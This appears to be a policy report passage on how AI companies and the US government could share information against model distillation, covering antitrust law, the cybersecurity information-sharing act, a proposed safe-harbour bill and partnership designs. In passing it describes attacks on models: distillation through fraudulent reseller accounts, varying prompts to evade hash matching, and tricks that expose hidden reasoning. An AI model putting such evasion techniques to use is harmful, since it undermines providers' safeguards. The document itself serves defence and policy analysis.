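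Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and some joint refusals to deal with a customer. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's actual harm to competition against its benefits. Just Security expects narrow exchanges of security information to pass this test. Telling a rival which internet addresses a fraudulent network uses has little effect on prices or choice and helps both companies protect their products.

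When courts weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors, they mainly count benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not bid against one another on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies therefore can't assume that a court would accept an agreement just because it protects national security.

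Even a company that would probably win an antitrust suit has reason to be careful about warning a rival, because customers can sue and, if they win, receive three times their losses. If a customer lost $100 million and had a 5% chance of winning, the expected cost to the companies would be $15 million, before legal fees. Much of the benefit of a warning also goes to the rival that receives it.

Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to review a plan in advance, but Just Security says the review often takes months. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) argues that the resulting uncertainty is hardest on start-ups, which can't afford a legal analysis of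 every collaboration.

Some lawyers think the companies are too cautious. In September, Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Antitrust law may also be an excuse for companies that don't want to help their rivals. Just Security considers the legal fears central but accepts that competition and personal rivalries play a part.

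### Safer and riskier exchanges

CNAS recommends that companies share identity, network and behavioural signals, but share prompts only as hashes, so that they don't reveal what customers wrote. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Two providers can therefore compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other the prompt itself.

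An ordinary hash changes completely if one word of the text changes, so a distiller could avoid a match by varying each request. The companies would have to hash only the fixed part of a template, or use a method that gives similar texts similar codes. Hashes also protect short items poorly, because someone who suspects that a hash stands for a particular email address can hash that address and compare the two.

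The table applies the general antitrust principles to distillation. A court would also consider how large the companies were and what they did with the information.

| What a company shares or proposes | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses used by fraudulent accounts | Lower | Technical information about a threat |
| Hashes of a template seen in many accounts | Lower | Reveals no prices or business plans |
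| A new trick for exposing hidden reasoning | Lower | Helps each company repair its own product |
| What a named customer pays | Higher | Helps rivals set prices or divide up customers |
| The release date of its next model | Higher | Helps rivals avoid competing |
| A common charge for refused requests | Higher | Fixes part of the price |
| A promise that none of them will serve a suspected distiller | Higher | May be an illegal boycott |

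A warning about a suspicious account falls between these groups. It is safer for Anthropic to pass on its evidence and let OpenAI check its own records and decide for itself than for the two companies to agree on what to do.

Privacy law complicates even the safer exchanges, and an antitrust exemption would not settle how it applies. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can disclose about their customers' messages and records. It lets them disclose some information to protect their own rights or property, but CNAS says nobody has settled whether this exception covers regular sharing across an industry.

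### The precedent from cybersecurity

Companies that wanted to warn one another about hackers once had the same difficulty. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers' warnings about antitrust had made some companies hesitant to share information about cyber threats with competitors. The agencies said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that the information was technical and limited, and excluded sensitive matters such as prices.

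The statement explained how the two agencies would enforce the law, but it couldn't stop a customer or a state from suing. Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or help one another for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed the law much, but it made companies far more certain of what was legal.

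The Act only partly covers distillation. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information in it. A trick that exposes Claude's encrypted reasoning fits this definition well, because it breaks confidentiality. Using a false name to return after a ban may also fit, since the Act covers information about ways of defeating a security control. But a distiller who collects ordinary answers through a valid account doesn't damage the system or see anything confidential. The Act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service.

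Experts disagree about what the Act covers. Just Security says that it does not cover the current risks from AI, while CNAS says that distillation does not fit neatly into it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about hackers, is more optimistic. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, though he would "absolutely" add distillation to them. Since most of the exchanges that Anthropic has disclosed came through fraudulent accounts, the Act may be more useful than Just Security suggests, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on it.

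The Act's future is also uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. A February 2026 renewal lasted until September 30, and a temporary spending law then extended the Act to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Members of both parties support renewing it until 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal unless it also bans the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

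The interruptions are a rough test of how much legal certainty matters. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in how companies share information, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Companies already used to cooperating seem to continue without a long-term guarantee. The AI companies began cooperating on distillation only in the spring of 2026, so they may need the guarantee more.

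### Requests for guidance and a new law

In April 2026 Kratsios promised to help companies coordinate better against distillation. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote several of Just Security's articles on the subject, asked the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm, in a statement like the one from 2014, that narrow cooperation on distillation and other AI security risks doesn't raise antitrust concerns. The agencies had opened a public inquiry on February 23 into how to replace the guidelines they had withdrawn, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. Several others, including the research organisation RAND, also asked the agencies to address AI security.

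The agencies had issued no such guidance by August 4. In October, the administration dismissed a much broader request from AI companies as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies wanted an exemption that would let them slow down AI development together, so the dismissal was not a reply to the institute, but it suggests the administration is suspicious of exemptions for the leading companies.

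The institute also wants Congress to pass a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from lawsuits. On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The institute had advised their offices on the text. The bill names distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by companies they control, where it poses a significant threat to national security. It would protect two activities:

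- Companies could exchange information or assistance to deal with such a risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit the release, development or use of AI to reduce the risk, if they first notified the Justice Department.

Just Security's reason for including joint delays is that, when several companies have equally good models, a distiller needs access to only one of them. A company that restricts its new model to trusted customers therefore gains little protection unless its rivals do the same. But courts may consider an agreement to restrict sales illegal in itself.

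A company that used the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and that any part of its conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. This discourages abuse, but lawyers would still have reason to worry, because the company might have to prove its protection in a lawsuit.

Bob Latta, who introduced the bill in the House with George Whitesides, had proposed much the same exemption in June as an amendment to the defence bill. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Google is the only Forum member listed as a supporter in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office.

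### The fear of a cartel

Critics worry that the largest AI companies could use a security exemption against their competitors. ProMarket warns that a defensive coalition could become a front for an illegal cartel. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies also gain when officials become warier of open-weight models.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Forum, run the cloud services on which many American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. If the three agreed to stop offering Kimi K3 because Moonshot had distilled Claude, some of their customers would probably switch to more expensive American models, including the three companies' own. The agreement might reduce a security risk, but it would also remove a cheaper competitor to those models.

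Companies that share their suspicions about customers could also harm small American developers. In the earlier example, 91% of the accounts that an accurate detector flagged belonged to honest customers. A customer whom Anthropic bans by mistake can now turn to OpenAI, but would have no comparable alternative if OpenAI accepted Anthropic's judgement without checking.

Supporters reply that the bill contains enough protection against this. Companies could not use the exemption to fix prices, divide up markets, organise a boycott or discuss prices and costs. They would need internal controls to stop anyone using the information they share for other purposes. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law, and injured customers could still sue over anything outside the exemption. Just Security concludes that abuse would be highly unlikely.

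The bill's text only partly supports this view. Its explicit ban on boycotts applies to exchanges of information, but not to agreements to delay or limit the release or use of AI. The cloud companies could therefore try to defend dropping Kimi K3 as a limit on its use. They would have to notify the Justice Department, but the public could not see the notice. The bill also omits two restrictions from the 2015 Act, which does not permit exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. Companies would find it hard to warn one another about a customer or coordinate a delay without discussing their customers or plans, but those discussions could also help them exclude a rival.

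Congress could reduce the danger by protecting exchanges of technical evidence about distillation separately from agreements to restrict models. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, wants any safe harbour to take account of the companies' market power and how concentrated the industry is. A strict test of this kind might exclude the Forum's members, who hold most of the evidence about distillation.

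ProMarket suggests using the Justice Department's existing procedure, in which companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. This procedure is too slow to use each time a researcher discovers an attack, but the Forum could ask once for approval of a standing exchange of account details and hashes, then use that exchange every day. The department's answer would not bind private plaintiffs, but it would give the companies' lawyers more to rely on than they have now.

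## Designs for a standing partnership between government and AI companies

Clearer antitrust law would let AI companies compare more of their records, but those records often identify only a reseller. Anthropic may see that a thousand accounts share a server in Singapore, and it can close them, but it can't follow the payments through foreign banks or make the server's owner reveal who rented it. The US government can attempt both. The FBI can ask foreign police for help, intelligence agencies can collect communications abroad, and the State Department can press other governments to act. But officials don't normally see the requests that customers send to Claude, so they may not know where to look. CNAS concludes that no company or agency has enough visibility, authority or incentive to stop distillation alone.

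### What is running and what is only announced

The government and AI companies already share some information. In April 2026 Toner told senators about several small, voluntary programmes, including ones at the NSA's AI Security Center and at CAISI. The government can offer intelligence on foreign adversaries and expertise on hacking and biological weapons, and the companies the patterns of misuse they have found and their methods of detecting it. Toner called the programmes highly valuable, but she didn't say how much of their work concerns distillation.

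The next day, the White House promised to share information about distillers with the companies. The most substantial public result so far is the September advisory, in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six developers and described their methods. A public advisory is a poor way to share the network addresses and account details that would help a company find particular distillers, because the distillers can read it too. The agencies may have shared such details privately, but outsiders can't tell how much or how quickly.

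Several other channels deal with related problems. An executive order of June 2 made it American policy to protect intellectual property from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). SOFX reports that the order also provides for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about such flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Neither arrangement fits distillation well, because a distiller with a false name and a working account usually doesn't need a software flaw.

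President Trump's June directive to the military and intelligence agencies comes closer to a standing partnership. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the directive offers "new partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to secure advanced AI. The fact sheet doesn't explain how a company would join or what it would receive.

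The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposed a more permanent body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Similar centres in other industries collect warnings about threats from their members and pass them on. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, and the centre would serve critical infrastructure such as power and banking. CNAS still described it as a proposal in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has opened it since.

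The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4. Trump said it will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and its members include Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A partnership on distillation would need officials responsible for intelligence, antitrust enforcement and sanctions, and the task force includes all three.

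The task force's published plans don't mention distillation by name, however. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A prompt that exposes hidden reasoning could count as a jailbreak, but a million ordinary requests from false accounts would have to come under "other issues". In November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

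It is also unclear which agency companies should call. CISA helped to write the September advisory, and its parent department was supposed to run the AI-ISAC. In August a report urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). But CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

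### How the proposals differ

There are four sets of proposals for a regular exchange on distillation. One is section 4 of H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on model extraction. The others come from CNAS, Toner, and IAPS, which set out its proposals in two papers from the spring of 2026.

| | H.R. 8283, section 4 | CNAS | IAPS | Toner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Owners of closed models and the Commerce Department | Developers, cloud providers, routing services, the NSA and CAISI | Developers, cloud providers, routing services and NIST | Leading developers, the NSA and CAISI |
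| What they share | Reports of attacks and account networks | Account, network and behavioural signals, hashed prompts, and intelligence on distillers | Technical signs of distillation and standards for defence | Patterns of misuse, defences and intelligence on adversaries |
| Who runs it | Commerce Department | An industry forum, with separate help from the NSA and CAISI | NIST | The agencies that run the existing programmes |
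| Voluntary? | Yes | Yes | Not stated, though NIST's frameworks usually are | Yes |
| Protection for companies | Limits on publishing confidential information | Guidance on antitrust and privacy law | Confidential channels and a study of legal barriers | Guidance on antitrust law |

The bill would let companies report attacks "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially" to the Commerce Department, but section 4 doesn't require the department to warn anyone else. Companies would receive published advice on detection and defence within 210 days of the bill becoming law, which is too slow for a campaign already under way. The department would also have to consult the victims, other companies and academic experts, but only owners of closed models could report confidentially. A routing service that owns no model couldn't, even though it may be the only company that knows which customer is sending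 requests to several hosts.

IAPS also points out that the bill doesn't expressly allow the Commerce Department to pass companies' reports to other agencies. Treasury officials preparing sanctions might therefore be unable to use the best evidence the government holds. IAPS wants to add that permission and have the government study whether antitrust and privacy law prevent companies from cooperating. It also thinks annual updates for three years may be too infrequent and end too soon, and suggests updates at least once a year for five years.

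CNAS proposes dividing the work by what each side does well. Companies would exchange warnings directly, without waiting for an agency to process them. The NSA would tell them what they can't learn from their own records, such as which organisation is behind an anonymous account or which servers a reseller uses. CAISI would write guidance for smaller American developers, such as World Labs and Chai Discovery, on checking business customers and spotting unusual traffic.

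Both halves of the CNAS design have precedents. Internet companies share hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, so that each can find and remove copies. The comparison with distillation is imperfect, because a copied terrorist video is objectionable wherever it appears, whereas an honest company may send the same template to two hosts. The model for the NSA's part is its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which gives defence contractors mostly unclassified information about threats.

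In its first paper, IAPS was more concerned about companies with weak defences. It proposed that NIST develop a framework of minimum standards for controlling access and for detecting, preventing and responding to distillation. Frontier developers were already sharing technical signs of distillation informally, and the framework would make this sharing permanent and extend it to other companies. Smaller hosts, cloud platforms and routing services would benefit most, because a distiller who can't get past Anthropic's checks will look for a company with looser ones. In October, members of Congress similarly asked for NIST guidance against distillation.

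Toner would rather expand the existing programmes than build one for distillation alone, because a separate programme could take staff away from detecting Chinese use of American AI for cyberattacks. CNAS replies in effect that a general centre can't handle the constant stream of signals about distillation that companies would need to exchange. The two positions are compatible if computers do most of the signal matching and the scarce human analysts cover every kind of misuse. Information about resellers is useful for detecting both distillation and cyberattacks. The proxy that Microsoft sued over in 2024 served people making sexual deepfakes, and the same kind of service can hide a distiller or a hacker.

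Reporting would be voluntary under all of these designs. The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft from June, would require developers to report incidents in categories that the government defines. Compulsory reports would give officials a more complete record, but they might also discourage companies from looking hard for distillation, since a company that detects more has more to report. Anthropic will probably use a voluntary channel, but cloud providers and routing services have less reason to, because they earn money from the traffic.

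### A campaign from first alert to decision

Suppose a channel like the one CNAS proposes exists, and Anthropic notices 600 accounts asking Claude to repair faulty software. The accounts use variations of one template and together send 80,000 requests a day through a reseller in Singapore. Anthropic can close them immediately, which stops the copying but warns the reseller, or leave them open to learn who the reseller's customer is. The company and the FBI may disagree about which to do, so a partnership would need to settle in advance who decides and how long an account can stay open.

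That afternoon Anthropic sends the other members a hash of the template, the reseller's network addresses and a description of the payment pattern, but not the text of the requests. OpenAI searches its records and finds nothing. A routing service finds that one of its customers, a company registered three weeks earlier, has sent the same template to several hosts. A cloud provider that also sells access to Claude doesn't know whether it may search its records, because it has promised customers not to share their requests with model developers. Its lawyers ask for two weeks to decide whether even confirming a match would break that promise.

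On Wednesday Anthropic and the routing service give the NSA the new company's name. An analyst finds an intercepted message showing that the company's director also rents servers for an AI laboratory in Beijing. The message is secret, and nobody at the routing service has a security clearance. CNAS suggests that the government sponsor clearances for a few people at the major developers and cloud providers, and Toner wants the government to make sure that slow processing doesn't keep employees from the information they need. But an employee with a clearance still can't explain to uncleared colleagues why they should close an account. An unclassified sentence such as "this customer probably buys access for a Chinese AI developer", with a confidence level but no source, would be more useful to the companies. The NSA might write this in a day, or take months if it fears exposing how it got the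 message. In many cases it will have no information to add.

Each company then makes its own decision about the accounts, which also reduces the antitrust risk. The government has more options but may take longer. CNAS would begin with the resellers. The Commerce Department could put them on the Entity List, the Treasury could tell banks to treat payments to them as a sign of financial crime, and the Justice Department could ask Singapore to investigate. Listing a reseller might not be enough by itself, because in June the Commerce Department didn't count answering a customer's requests as an export. Anthropic could close the reseller's accounts, but another host might legally keep serving the reseller. CNAS therefore wants the President to use emergency powers to forbid such services, and Congress to give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access.

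IAPS suggests using a less familiar law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It requires the President to identify foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. The President must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on them. The law also covers anyone who gave the thieves significant support, which might include a reseller. The government first used the law on February 24, 2026. IAPS accepts that treating a model's abilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation, and in its second paper it asks Congress to write that interpretation into H.R. 8283. Doing so would revive the broad idea of theft that Sokhansanj warned could spread to disputes between American companies. IAPS would also bar federal agencies from using the distillers' models,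 except for security and research.

Any of these penalties could stall for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The State Department may be preparing for trade talks with Beijing, or the FBI may want the reseller to stay in business while it investigates.

Delay does more harm when a campaign is large. The one that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators ran for 45 days and averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, the operators would have collected 3.2 million exchanges if the companies had taken five days to recognise the campaign and close the accounts, and 19.2 million, two thirds of the eventual total, if they had taken 30 days. The companies therefore need to be able to act on their own evidence within days. Attribution and penalties can come later, because they are meant to discourage the next campaign.

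### Privacy, trust and the interests of the members

Customers have reason to object if a company sends their account details to an intelligence agency because a program flagged their requests. In the earlier example of an accurate detector, 91% of flagged accounts belonged to honest customers. The CNAS proposal would limit sharing to signals that don't reveal the content of requests, and would exclude personal information about legitimate users. But a company can't apply that exclusion until it knows who is legitimate. It would be safer to share the hashed template first and hold back names and payment details until another host or a second kind of evidence supports the suspicion.

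The Stored Communications Act is another reason for caution, because it is generally stricter about disclosing customer records to the government than to other companies. This favours the CNAS arrangement, in which companies compare signals among themselves and approach the NSA only about the cases that remain suspicious. The forum could also delete unconfirmed reports after a fixed period.

A partnership might make weak evidence look stronger. A reader could take the agencies' September statement about MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model as independent confirmation of Anthropic's account, when it may rest entirely on that account. The partners could reduce this risk by recording the source of each claim and including it whenever they share the claim. Toner also wants the FBI and the intelligence agencies to look for emails and memos in which Chinese developers planned their campaigns.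 Such documents would be evidence that didn't come from a competitor.

An independent auditor could check the companies' records. Toner describes auditors who examine sensitive material on a developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. She is writing about safety information, but an auditor could inspect the logs behind a distillation claim in the same way. The government could require an audit before it penalised anyone on the strength of a company's report, though hosts wouldn't need one to send each other a quick warning.

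Besides security, large American developers would gain free help from the NSA and influence over what counts as suspicious, and they might learn before anyone else that a Chinese competitor faced sanctions. The government could keep its plans for penalties out of the channel and admit small hosts on the same terms as large ones. Published guidance is only a partial substitute for membership, because CNAS wants CAISI to leave out details of detection methods that would help distillers avoid them. A small company outside the forum would therefore get less useful information than Google and OpenAI have.

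Academic researchers could lose more. A doctoral student who collects 50,000 answers to variations of one question, to study how chatbots reason, may look much like a distiller. At present, a false alarm might lead one provider to close her account. If several providers trusted the first one's judgement, she could lose access to every leading American model, and her name might end up in a government file. Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate work.

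The partners could limit the harm from mistaken warnings by sharing evidence instead of conclusions, so that each host has to review a student's account before restricting it. They could also let researchers register large projects in advance and, when a warning proves wrong, send a correction to everyone who received it. A blanket exemption for universities wouldn't work, because at least one large reseller appeared to use accounts connected with American universities.

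No partnership can remove what a student model has already learned, or stop other developers from distilling published models such as Kimi K3. Closing accounts protects only the abilities that the best open-weight models don't yet have. That benefit is limited, but it recurs because each new model gives distillers something new to copy, and Anthropic alone released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. If open-weight models caught up, the exchange would matter less for distillation, though the companies could still use it against fraud and hacking.

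### Measuring whether it works

The number of accounts the companies close is a poor measure of success, because it could rise either because detection improved or because distillation increased. The count of attempted attacks that H.R. 8283 calls for has the same problem. A better measure is how many exchanges a campaign completes before the hosts stop it. If the typical figure fell from ten million to half a million, distillers would get less from each attempt, although they might respond by running more and smaller campaigns.

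This still leaves out the campaigns that nobody detects. The partnership could estimate their number because it would have two lists compiled by different methods, one from the companies' logs and one from foreign intelligence. Biologists use the same technique to count fish, by marking some of them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimated total is

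$$\hat N = \frac{n_1\, n_2}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of campaigns the companies found, $n_2$ is the number the intelligence agencies found, and $m$ is the number on both lists. If the companies found 12, the agencies found 10, and 6 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 campaigns. Together the partners would know of 16 and would have missed about 4.

The two sides would have to complete their lists before comparing them, because a tip from the NSA would otherwise put the same campaign on both lists. The estimate will also be too low if large, careless campaigns are easy for everyone to find. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be wrong by several campaigns, but it would at least show whether the known cases were most of the total or a small part.

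Test campaigns would give firmer figures. CNAS proposes that the forum hire friendly hackers to probe its members' defences. The hackers could run 20 harmless distillation campaigns through several hosts without warning the detection teams. If the members caught 6 of the 20 before the exchange began and 14 of 20 similar ones a year later, the improvement would be unlikely to be due to chance. The testers would also know exactly how many answers they had collected before each host stopped them, a number the companies can only estimate for a real campaign.

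The partners should also count their mistakes, including how many honest customers lost access because of a shared warning and how long they waited to get it back. They could check whether the government was contributing by recording how often its information led a company to an account it hadn't already suspected. If that almost never happened, the companies could run the exchange themselves and leave the government to deal with the resellers.

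Prices in the Chinese resale market offer a way to check whether the partnership is working without relying on anyone in it. If false accounts became harder to get and keep, the usual price of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens should rise. It should rise more for models whose hosts belong to the exchange than for other models. Anyone tracking the prices would have to check that resellers weren't keeping them down by swapping in cheaper models.
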